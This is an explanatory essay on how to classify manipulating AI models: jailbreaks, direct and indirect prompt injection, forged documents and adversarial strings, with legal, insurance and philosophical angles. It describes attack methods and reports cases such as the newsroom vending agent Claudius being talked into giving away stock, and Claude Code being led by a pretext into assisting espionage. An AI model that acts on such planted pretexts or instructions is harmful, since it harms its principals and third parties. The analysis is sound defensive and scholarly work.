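# Is manipulating an AI model into breaking its rules social engineering, hacking or something new?

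## What people do to language models, and the three answers

A language model is a program trained on text that produces its output by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. ChatGPT and Claude are language models with a chat interface. Their developers try to stop them from helping with things like weapons or malicious software, but people keep finding ways around the restrictions. Some tell the model a false story, some plant instructions in a document it will read for someone else, and some feed it strings of characters that are meaningless to humans.

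Security specialists, AI companies and lawyers disagree about how to classify manipulating an AI model into breaking its rules. Some call it social engineering, the security term for getting access, information or action by deceiving or pressuring a person instead of breaking a technical barrier. Others call it hacking, the exploitation of a machine. A third group thinks both terms are misleading.

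### How a model works and what holds it back

A model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It takes in a stretch of text, computes how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the end and starts again. In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions, because it only ever handles the next token. The developer's rules, the user's question and the contents of a web page reach it as one sequence. Markers show which part came from whom, but a model has only learned from examples how to treat them. Willison (2026) describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which models relied more on the style of a passage than on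 the marker around it.

After its first training, on a very large body of text, a model will continue almost anything, including a request for bomb-making instructions. Developers therefore train it further, on sample conversations and ratings of its answers, until a refusal becomes the likely continuation of a prohibited request. Refusal is a learned tendency rather than the result of code that looks for forbidden subjects, so a model may refuse one wording of a request and answer another.

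Developers also add other safeguards. The system prompt is written instructions that the developer places before the user's text, usually out of the user's sight. It can set the model's task or forbid particular outputs, but it is part of the same sequence as the text it should govern. A classifier is a smaller automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. Because it runs separately, it can stop an answer that the model has already produced. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) adds that the company can update such monitors quickly when it discovers a new attack.

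An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can browse, send messages, make payments or change files for someone. The model still only produces text. Ordinary software around it treats some of that text as commands, carries them out, and adds the results to the text the model reads. This exposes the model to more text from strangers, and means that a bad output can lead to an action. Companies respond by limiting the tools. OpenAI's agent asks for confirmation before it completes a purchase, and users can run it without logging in to their accounts. When a model runs code, OpenAI confines the code to a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage whatever the model was led to write.

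### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The user is attacking the developer's rules. Prompt injection is untrusted text that a model treats as instructions, against the wishes of its developer or user.

The second term, prompt injection, dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had shown how to override the instructions of a simple translation tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The tool gave the model one sentence telling it to translate, followed by whatever the user typed. Goodside typed a counter-instruction, and the model followed that instead. The programmer Simon Willison (2022) named the trick in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, modelling the term on SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command.

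Within two years, Willison (2024) was complaining that people wrote "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. In *Prompt injection*, a collection of posts, Willison (2025) applies the term when somebody has joined trusted text to untrusted text, so coaxing a bare model into a forbidden answer doesn't count. In Goodside's example, the person typing attacked the developer of the tool. In the indirect form, which now gets most of the attention, the attacker is an outsider who may never touch the system. Willison's standard illustration is an assistant that reads its owner's email. A stranger sends the owner a message containing an order to forward confidential sales figures. If the assistant obeys, the victim is the owner, who only asked for help with the inbox.

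OpenAI defines prompt injection more narrowly. A later version of its *Understanding prompt injections* describes a third party, "not the user nor the AI", who misleads the model. Goodside's original demonstration would no longer count under that wording.

Willison insisted on the distinction because the stakes differ. The usual harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot, whereas an injection could do anything the surrounding application could do. That was a fair estimate in March 2024, but the part about jailbreaks is now out of date. In June 2026 a reported jailbreak prompted a United States export control directive, which led Anthropic to cut off all customers' access to its model Claude Fable 5.

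The estimate of injection is harder to check. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranked it first among the risks of language model applications in August 2026, for the third year in a row according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The ranking is based mostly on a vote among practitioners. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and that injection would have fallen out of the top ten if the ranking had used only these incidents. OWASP attributes the low count to good defences. The count could also be low because few attackers had started using injection, and OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not seen attackers adopt the technique to any significant extent.

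Even careful writers cannot fully separate jailbreaking from prompt injection. If a chatbot's restrictions are in its system prompt, a user who overrides them has jailbroken the product by prompt injection. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, lists overriding earlier instructions first among its jailbreak strategies. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes its writer's change of mind about the distinction after a public discussion involving Willison and Goodside.

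Lawyers mostly do not distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking. Kilovaty's *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024) defines prompt injection as a user's deliberate bypassing of content restrictions, which Willison calls jailbreaking. Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney also use "prompt injection" as their general term in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, which examines the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main United States federal law against hacking. A legal conclusion about "prompt injection" may therefore apply to someone who argues a chatbot out of a refusal but not to a stranger who sends an email containing instructions meant for the model.

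### Five test cases

The following cases differ in whether anyone lies, whether the attacker is the user, and whether a human could fall for the same attack.

- In the false credential, a user claims a profession or an authority, such as that of a doctor or a police officer, to make a refused request look legitimate. The model has nothing but the user's word to go on.
- The hidden instruction is text that somebody places in a CV or an email for an agent to read. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains concealed text telling the recruiter's system to approve the candidate for interview.
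- The forged document is a false paper, perhaps an invoice or a receipt, that somebody shows to an agent in control of money or goods. The agent pays or ships just as it would for a genuine one.
- The meaningless string is a run of characters that an attacker computes and adds to a request, after which the model answers what it had refused. No person would find the characters persuasive, or even readable.
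- In the honest rewording, a user puts a refused request differently and tells no lie. Testers of Claude Fable 5 met a refusal when they asked for a security review of some code, and then got usable results by asking the model to repair the code.

The false credential and the meaningless string are jailbreaks in the ordinary sense when a user uses them against a model's safeguards. The hidden instruction is indirect prompt injection. The forged document puts a false statement where the agent looks for facts. Neither term fits it well, because it need not contain any instruction and the agent may break no rule by acting on it.

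People disagree about whether the honest rewording is a jailbreak. In the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic spoke of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while security expert Katie Moussouris, whom Willison quotes, thought the model had worked as intended.

### Three answers

OpenAI explicitly gives the first answer, social engineering. Its 2025 explainer calls prompt injection "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI" and compares it to phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into giving away sensitive information. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes the case more fully. Early attacks could be simple commands on a web page. As models improved, attackers began using pretexts. One example from 2025 was disguised as routine office correspondence and assured the assistant that it had full authorization. It worked half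 the time in testing. OpenAI likens the agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Customers will lie to that worker, so a sensible employer caps the refunds and doesn't rely on the worker to detect every lie. The comparison is a good guide to design, but it also suits vendors, because nobody expects a company to employ staff who can never be fooled.

The second answer is hacking, because the target is a computer. In the post that named prompt injection, Willison called it "a form of security exploit", meaning an input or action that uses a flaw to make a system do something it was not meant to do. MITRE likewise describes jailbreaks as "privilege escalation" (gaining powers that the attacker does not have) and "defense evasion". Kilovaty makes a legal argument that a user who knowingly gets past a model's restrictions gains access to a computer without authorization. *Hacking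 Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025) repeats the argument at length but offers ways to limit prosecution to serious cases. Both pieces call the restrictions "hard-coded", which is a weak point in the argument. The term roughly fits a classifier that blocks requests, but it fits a trained tendency to refuse much less well, and Kilovaty concedes that it is difficult to say when a model's restrictions amount to a real barrier.

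The third answer is that neither definition fits. Social engineering requires deceiving a person, and hacking, as most people picture it, requires breaking a technical barrier. Getting a model to follow a stranger's plain English arguably does neither. Among writers on security, David C comes closest to this position, describing prompt injection as a "new class" of vulnerability. But David C also proposes borrowing an old idea, the confused deputy, which is a program with privileges that is led to use them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" whose owners can only reduce the risk. The novelty claimed here is therefore fairly narrow, and has more to do with the lack of a complete fix than with the nature of the act.

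Some of this disagreement comes from people looking at different attacks. OpenAI and David C write mainly about outsiders who plant text, while Kilovaty writes mainly about the model's own users. The answers can also be combined in practice. OpenAI combines its social engineering view with conventional security analysis, and OWASP lists prompt injection among software risks while advising developers to plan for "when the model is fooled". There is near agreement on engineering, with OpenAI, David C and OWASP all telling developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

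### What turns on the choice

The label matters more outside engineering, most directly in criminal law. If a jailbreak is hacking, a user who gets a chatbot past a refusal may have committed a federal crime in the United States. Kilovaty notes that the charge is likely to be a felony when the information obtained is worth more than $5,000. If a jailbreak is closer to deception, prosecutors would look to fraud law and would have to find a lie and someone or something that relied on it, but the honest rewording contains no lie.

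Insurance raises a similar problem. Business insurance often covers computer fraud and the deception of employees under separate clauses, with separate limits. A company whose AI agent has paid a forged invoice needs to know which clause covers the loss, if either does.

The choice also affects what a person who discovers a weakness should do about it. Researchers who find a software flaw usually report it to the maker, which repairs it and sometimes pays them. There is no such routine for a lie that worked on a clerk. OpenAI's reward program for prompt injection falls between the two. It pays researchers who show a realistic way to expose users' data, but not those who only find wording that gets a model past a refusal.

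Views also differ on who is to blame. OpenAI advises users to give their agents narrow instructions and check each confirmation carefully, much as an employer might warn staff about phishing. Willison objects that leaving security decisions to end users burdens them unfairly. David C addresses the people who build and own the system, telling them that a language model may be the wrong tool if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

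## Social engineering, and whether its target must be human

OpenAI's answer works only if a machine can be the target of social engineering. Most definitions are older than language model agents. The standard ones all mention a person, though some depend on that person much more than others.

### What the definitions require

NIST's *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the United States standards agency, collects definitions from several government documents. One describes an attempt "to trick someone into revealing information", such as a password. Another describes deceiving "an individual" by associating with them to gain their confidence and trust. SNIA's *social engineering*, a dictionary entry from a data storage association, repeats the wording of an international standard: "manipulating people into performing actions or divulging confidential information".

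Practitioners can define social engineering much more broadly. Christopher Hadnagy, a consultant whom companies hire to test their staff, defines it in *What Is Social Engineering?* as "any act that influences someone to take an action", whether or not the action is in that person's interest. This definition includes influence that involves no lie and causes no loss. *Social Engineering Defined*, a page from Hadnagy's organization with nearly the same wording, counts doctors, salespeople and parents among social engineers. In Hadnagy's own example, which is more typical of the trade, a client wanted to know whether warehouse employees followed company policy, and Hadnagy got into the warehouses by playing a role instead of breaking in.

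The academic definition is the strictest. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Social Engineering in Cybersecurity*, drew on more than 450 studies and defined social engineering as an attack that exploits "human vulnerability through social interaction". They regard human weakness as what distinguishes it from other computer attacks, and they list 43 such weaknesses, including greed, fear, laziness and helpfulness. They say social interaction requires two or more "human roles", but they allow the target to be "a virtual human role". They mention bots as an example of such a role when they discuss attackers, but give no example for targets. They were writing before ChatGPT, so the phrase is weak evidence that they would count an AI model as a target.

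In one of their scenarios, a caller tells a technical support worker that the chief executive has authorized an urgent remote connection to the company's network, and adds that a colleague has set one up before. This story is a pretext, a false account of who is asking or why. The worker has discretion to set up the connection or decline, and the story influences that decision. If it works, the caller gains access that the worker's principal (the company the worker acts for) would not have allowed.

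Not every definition contains all four elements. Hadnagy's requires only the influence. NIST's definitions leave out discretion, although it makes little sense to trick someone who has no choice to make.

A pretext does not seem to need a human target, since whether a story is false depends on the sender and the facts. The principal's refusal also does not depend on who or what the principal employs. It is harder to say whether discretion and influence require a human. A password check has no discretion, because no story will change its result. An agent may grant or refuse the same request depending on what else the message contains, and organizations use agents partly for that flexibility. That flexibility is discretion in a practical sense, whether or not a model believes anything.

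Replacing "someone" with "agent" would therefore change little in the NIST and Hadnagy definitions. The substitution works less well in the definition from Wang and colleagues. Developers train models to be helpful, so one of the 43 weaknesses has a counterpart in machines, but greed and fear have no obvious counterpart.

### Definitions written for machines

Some researchers have written new definitions to cover AI targets. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, calls social engineering "synthetic" when the recipient is an AI agent, even if the sender is human. The sender must have an adversarial purpose, misrepresent something that matters to the task, and intend to exploit the agent's response to a social cue, such as a claim of authority or a reminder of an earlier promise. Boots doesn't assume that the agent feels trust or duty, and includes attempts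 that the agent refuses.

The misrepresentation can be subtle. In one of Boots's examples, a research service truthfully identifies itself as registered, then falsely claims that its registration entitles it to approve a publication.

In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), the attacker tries to cause a financial loss or a leak of sensitive information, but may only converse with the agent from outside, over several turns. The attacker may not change the system prompt or plant instructions in the results of the agent's tools, so that any harmful action must come from the agent's own decisions.

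*When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies web pages that mislead agents without prompt injection. In its opening example, an agent is filling in a survey when a pop-up asks it to verify the user's identity. The agent enters the user's personal details, apparently as one more step in the survey. Lures like this worked 67.5% of the time on average across five agent frameworks. Wu and colleagues count a lure as an attack only if it contradicts what the agent already knows, such as a bank's real web address, or leads to an action outside the user's goal. They do not count it as an attack if an agent enters personal data to book a flight the user wanted and nothing on the page conflicts with what the agent knows.

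OpenAI's explainer classifies prompt injection as a type of social engineering, but Wu and colleagues treat the two as separate. Boots thinks they overlap, because a message can falsely claim the user's approval and also instruct the agent to proceed. Boots's view seems the most accurate, since a planted instruction may come with or without a false story.

### OpenAI's argument, step by step

In its March 2026 post, OpenAI starts with attackers' shift from crude orders, such as those planted in a Wikipedia article, to messages with a pretext. It argues that a filter in front of the agent will usually miss these newer messages, because recognizing one is as hard as recognizing a lie, often without the necessary context.

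An employer who expects some customers' lies to succeed caps the refunds a customer service worker can give, and a developer should limit an AI agent in the same way.

To apply this, OpenAI looks for a source, which is any way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink, which is something the agent can do that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attacker needs both. ChatGPT's Safe Url protection works at the sink. It is designed to detect when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and has the assistant try another way.

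The office email that worked half the time came from outside security researchers. It reads like a follow-up to a meeting and lists routine personnel tasks, including one to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a supposed compliance system. In the test, the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source on a new employee process. That broad request probably helped the attacker, because it sent the assistant looking for this kind of material. The email has all four elements of social engineering, but it also includes an assurance about the assistant's authorization, which would be pointless in a message meant to fool a human.

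OpenAI's argument supports the practical advice better than it supports calling prompt injection social engineering. If nobody can reliably detect malicious text, limiting the damage makes sense whatever the attack is called. David C reaches much the same advice by treating the model as a confused deputy. The best attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, but that doesn't make all prompt injection a type of it. The orders in the Wikipedia article, for example, were also prompt injection and needed no pretext.

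OpenAI has not been consistent about the label either. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), on the agent in its web browser, contrasts prompt injection with "phishing humans or exploiting system vulnerabilities of the browser". Taken literally, that makes prompt injection neither social engineering nor conventional hacking.

### The Decoder's objection

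The same post on Atlas predicts that prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", will probably never be fully solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls this comparison misleading. Social engineering exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits the architecture of language models, which cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. Companies can train people to recognize scams, but OpenAI has to find a technical fix for prompt injection. On this view, equating the two shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because humans do.

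Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, also blamed the design, telling Fortune that AI browsers delegate authority to a system without strong isolation or a clear permission model (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

The technical half of the objection is right about planted instructions, but it does not cover false information. A model that never mistook data for instructions would still have to judge whether an invoice was genuine, and a good forgery could get past it, as it could get past a human clerk. The Decoder also assumes that an attack counts as social engineering only if it exploits a human weakness. Wang and colleagues would agree, but the NIST and Hadnagy definitions don't mention weaknesses.

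OpenAI's March 2026 post contains a fairly good reply on responsibility, although The Decoder was responding to the earlier post and could not have considered it. OpenAI compares the agent to an employee and writes that a support agent, "human or AI, must have limitations placed on their capabilities". It tells developers to implement the controls a human would need in the same position. This makes whoever designs the system responsible for containment, just as an employer who let a new clerk pay out unlimited refunds would be partly to blame for losses to dishonest customers.

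Part of the worry remains, because some of OpenAI's protections end by asking the user a question, and OpenAI concedes in its explainer that its advice to users may not prevent every attack. It is also unclear who the employer is in this comparison when a private person uses ChatGPT, since that person gives the orders but OpenAI builds most of the controls.

### Forged board minutes in a newsroom

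Journalists at The Wall Street Journal may have given the clearest public demonstration of social engineering against an agent. In mid-November 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs set up a vending operation in the newsroom, run by Claudius, a customized version of Claude. Claudius was instructed to generate profits, and it ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Joanna Stern's report for the Journal, republished by To Vima, describes what happened after nearly 70 journalists had joined the chat.

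Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, sent more than 140 messages trying to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it eventually announced a free-for-all. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, cited a fake company rule and demanded that Claudius stop charging, and all prices dropped to zero. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

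Anthropic then switched to a newer model and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as a chief executive to supervise Claudius. For a while Claudius turned down requests for lower prices. Long returned with forged documents, including a PDF stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the Journal's employees, and minutes of an invented board meeting that had supposedly suspended Seymour Cash's powers of approval and all sales for profit. Claudius passed the supposed decision on to Seymour Cash, which eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

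All four elements are present. The forged papers were a pretext, and the agents' earlier refusals show that they had discretion over prices. The forgeries changed the outcome, and giving away the stock went against the instruction to make a profit. The AI Incident Database, a public register of failures involving AI, lists the Journal and Andon Labs as the parties harmed.

An attack can be social engineering even when the company being tested has agreed to it, and so arguably nobody is cheated. Anthropic had invited the attack on Claudius, and its *Project Vend* (2025) describes the newsroom as a chance to test Claudius in "an adversarial environment we didn't control". Hadnagy's clients also consented, and talking his way into their warehouses is still considered social engineering.

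The trial is a poor guide to how easily other agents would give in to manipulation. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic offers its users. Anthropic also wrote that it had built in no new classifiers or other sophisticated defences against jailbreaks.

The two accounts also offer different explanations. Stern reports that people at Anthropic and Andon Labs suspected the accumulated conversation had made it easier for the model to lose track of its goals. In its own account, Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the model to be helpful. The company writes that Claudius's "eagerness to please" made it "a mark", a con artist's word for a victim, for some of Anthropic's own staff. One employee claimed, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted for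 a particular name for the chief executive agent. Claudius ended up announcing that a staff member had become the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in.

Some remedies for human gullibility also worked on Claudius. Anthropic made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product, and concluded that "bureaucracy matters". Adding a second approver, Seymour Cash, was much less useful. It granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. A company that requires two signatures on a payment relies on the two people not making the same mistake, but Anthropic notes that Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model.

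### Spies who posed as security testers

Real attackers have also used a pretext. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target roughly 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators got it to start by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and presenting the operation as defensive testing. Anthropic calls this "social engineering" of the model, with the term in quotation marks.

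In a summary published under the same title, Anthropic says instead that the attackers told Claude that Claude itself was an employee of a cybersecurity firm. Both claims are pretexts, but the one in the summary would seldom work on a human, since people generally know where they work. Anthropic also describes the act in the summary as both jailbreaking and "effectively tricking" the model, so it evidently did not consider the two labels incompatible.

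Besides telling Claude a false story, the attackers divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and hid the overall purpose. Thieves can use a similar method on an office, asking several clerks for one harmless detail each. Anthropic's full report calls role-play "the key", but the company reports no comparison with the same tasks presented without the story, so it is hard to know how much the lie contributed to the attackers' success.

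The principal also differs between the two cases. Long and Barry were customers of a business, and the business bore the cost. The spies were Claude's users, and the principal whose rules they got around was Anthropic. The organizations they broke into were third parties with no say in what Claude did.

### The five test cases

The table applies the four elements to the test cases, leaving aside whether the target is human.

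| Case | Pretext | Discretion | Influence through what the message conveys | Gain the principal would not allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False credential | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden instruction | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forged document | Yes | Yes, unless the agent accepts every document in the right format | Yes | Yes |
| Meaningless string | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Honest rewording | No lie, but perhaps a concealed purpose | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

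Giving an AI model a false credential or a forged document counts as social engineering, and a human could fall for either in much the same way. But the label depends on facts outside the conversation. A doctor and an impostor can type the same words and get the same answer, though only the impostor has used a pretext.

Whether a hidden instruction counts as social engineering depends on its text. A bare order to approve a job applicant contains no false story for the model to believe. The applicant deceives the recruiter, who cannot see the order, but the model, not the recruiter, acts on it. OpenAI's post on Atlas describes a similar attack, found by an AI system the company had trained to search for weaknesses. The system planted an email containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the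 resignation instead. OpenAI says the agent treated the planted text as authoritative, which sounds more like a mistake about whose orders to follow than belief in a convincing lie. The email about personnel tasks, with its meeting and false authorization, fits the label much better.

The meaningless string does not qualify as social engineering. It asserts nothing, so it cannot be a pretext, and it gives the model nothing resembling a reason to comply. Using one is closer to drugging a guard than to lying to one. It also fails Boots's test, because it contains neither a misleading claim nor a social cue. Hadnagy's definition would include it if a model can be "someone", because the definition covers any act that influences the target, but that would make drugging the guard social engineering too. The string is also a problem for OpenAI's explainer, because an attacker could put one beside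 a planted command on a web page, which would be prompt injection without deception.

The honest rewording is a doubtful case for two reasons. First, the testers who asked Claude Fable 5 to repair some code told no lie, and if they wanted the repaired code, their request was not misleading either. But someone who only wants to find the weaknesses can use the same words and let them suggest a more innocent purpose, as con artists often do. Second, the developer may not have objected to the result, given Moussouris's view that the model had worked as intended. Boots records a case as indeterminate when the evidence does not establish an adversarial purpose. Many honest rewordings would fall into that category, because a request to repair code looks the same from a defender as from an attacker.

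## Whether a model can be deceived or persuaded

An impostor who claims to be a doctor deceives a receptionist by getting the receptionist to believe it. It is not obvious that a language model believes anything when the impostor types the same claim to it. If it does not, the impostor has not deceived it, and the trick is social engineering only in a figurative sense.

### Deception, persuasion and manipulation

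James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) discusses the traditional definition of deception, which is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deception requires that someone actually come to hold the false belief. It doesn't require a false statement. Someone can deceive by wearing a police uniform, or by saying something true that implies something false, which philosophers call a palter. Rewording a request truthfully while concealing its purpose may be a palter.

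Some philosophers, including Mahon, add that the deceiver must produce the false belief through evidence. On this view, Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book pretending to prove that there are vampires in England and the book convinces Ben. Causing the same belief by drugging Ben or operating on his brain wouldn't be deception.

Persuasion means changing a mind by giving reasons or making an appeal, and it can be honest. A real doctor who explains to a model why a patient needs an unusual dose is trying to persuade it.

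Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or subverts the target's reason. Philosophers usually contrast it with both rational persuasion and coercion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) shows that they disagree about the details. If manipulation has to bypass reason completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising would, then guilt trips and nagging don't count, because their targets think about them and usually notice them. Some philosophers instead define manipulation as trickery that leaves the target with a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a bad reason, all of which Iago does to Othello. Others define it as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as a threat to sulk. Neither definition covers both nagging and Iago's trickery, so several philosophers count either trickery or pressure as manipulation.

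### The argument from lack of belief

The objection to calling these attacks social engineering has two premises:

1. Deceiving something means giving it a false belief, so only a believer can be the victim.
2. Language models have no beliefs.
3. Therefore nobody deceives a language model, and "social engineering" of a model is a metaphor.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, takes a position close to this conclusion, explaining the way people talk about chatbots as make-believe.

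The first premise follows from the traditional definition of deception, although it does not require the victim to be a person. Mahon applies the definition to anything capable of belief, possibly including dogs and chimpanzees. Lying is more restricted, because liars must think they are addressing a person who can understand them. Mahon names robots and goldfish among the things nobody can lie to. An impostor might therefore deceive a model without lying to it.

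Some AI researchers use a looser definition of deception. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025), the target, which can be another AI agent, only has to register "(or believe)" a signal and then act as if it meant something untrue. The first premise is false on this definition, since a system can register something without believing it. *An Assessment of Model-On-Model Deception* (2024) likewise describes language models as "susceptible to deception". But this usage can't refute the objection, because the objector can reply that the researchers are using the same metaphor.

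The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. Social engineering includes pressuring people as well as deceiving them, so proving that models can't be deceived would not show that they can't be socially engineered. It would rule out the two clearest cases, false credentials and forged documents, so the second premise is still important.

### Whether a model has beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that belief shows in behaviour. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards a system means assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. In his view, if this predicts the system's behaviour reliably, and better than any manageable description of its parts, the system has those beliefs. Dennett still considered belief a matter of fact. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary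 of one of his chapters, quotes the phrase "a perfectly objective phenomenon".

One worry is that this would mean thermostats have beliefs, since they act as if they thought the room was cold. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would allow talk of belief only when the belief ties together episodes that otherwise have separate explanations, which he calls the unity condition. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

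Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the question experimentally. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result. For each case, the researchers asked 16 questions, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out or accept a bet at certain odds.

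Smolin and Wilder then tried to summarize the model's view of each case in a single number between 0 and 1, its supposed degree of belief. A higher number always had to make the corresponding action more likely, as a stronger belief should. They inferred the number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models did much worse, and they also changed how sure they had to be before acting when the same choice was rephrased as a bet.

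By Dennett's standard, this is fairly good evidence against the second premise, though it does not directly show that anyone can deceive a model. The Werewolf games come closest, because one player has to hide a role from the others, but Smolin and Wilder measured whether a model's answers were consistent with each other, not whether the werewolf had fooled it. They also found, in two models, that about half the variation in the probability a model gave for a case depended on which line of reasoning it happened to write first. Some beliefs may therefore last only for a single conversation, in which case a lie told in one chat would not deceive the model in the next.

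DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that the standard makes it too easy to attribute mental states to AI systems. Smolin and Wilder themselves concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

There is also evidence that models abandon some apparent beliefs very easily. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) put false statements, such as that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, to eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. After a model rejected a statement, they pressured it without offering any evidence. For example, they might get the model to agree that they were friends and that friends trust each other, then ask it to trust them about Barcelona. Some models gave in, and others abandoned even 2 + 2 = 4 under a different kind of pressure.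 The newer models often resisted longer.

Sokol and colleagues treat this as evidence that the tested commitments were not core beliefs, the kind people protect even when they can't answer a challenge. The models could still have ordinary beliefs, such as where a friend lives, which people give up when somebody credible corrects them. An attacker's lie is usually about something ordinary, like who the user is or whether the company owes money, so a model without core beliefs could still be deceived. The appeal to friendship is also an example of manipulation by pressure, since it gives no reason to think that Barcelona is the capital.

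### Deceiving a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, think it makes little sense to speak literally of a model's beliefs. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a model asked to think of an object doesn't choose one. It gives answers that are consistent with its earlier answers, and if the user regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object. But a model can play a character who has beliefs, such as a helpful assistant. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models that seem to deceive people, but their view also implies that a user who falsely claims to be a doctor can deceive the character the model is playing.

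A model playing a character can pay out real money when that character is deceived, unlike an actor playing Othello. Nobody would call Iago's deception of Othello social engineering of the actor. Shanahan and colleagues write that the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot" once the role-play can have real effects through tools such as email. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan went further and expected that people would increasingly be able to speak of a conversational agent's beliefs without implied scare quotes.

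The theatrical view helps to distinguish a false story that misinforms the character, which is clearly deception, from one that gives the model a different character to play, which may not be. The forged board minutes in the newsroom seem to have misinformed Claudius, which went on acting as a shopkeeper but with wrong information about the shop. The messages insisting that Claudius was a Soviet vending machine seem closer to giving the model a new character.

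The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that there is any lasting character to deceive. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, quote his argument that each step in a conversation is a separate piece of processing, so ten exchanges might run in ten different data centres. On this view, the continuous companion is the user's illusion. Keeling and Street answer that the character exists in the conversation and not in any one machine. If assigning beliefs to the character is the efficient way to predict the conversation, then by Dennett's standard it has those beliefs. They consider this plausible but don't claim to have proved it. Birch's objection is weaker for short attacks, because an impostor whose first message works doesn't need the character to last, and on their reading Birch allows that a model could in principle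 have momentary mental states.

### Belief inside the model

The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein hold that a believer must have internal representations of the world as well as dispositions to act on them. They reply to several sceptical arguments, including that a system fed only text cannot understand anything outside it, but they admit that the data is "not decisive".

Researchers who build lie detectors for models face a similar problem, because they must know what a model believes before they can say it is lying. *Telling FIBS* (2026) proposes several sufficient conditions for belief. Under one, a model believes a statement if it is known to predict certain training text well and could not have done so without absorbing the statement. This condition works for facts learned in training, but it can't be used to determine whether a model believes that the user it has just met is a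 doctor.

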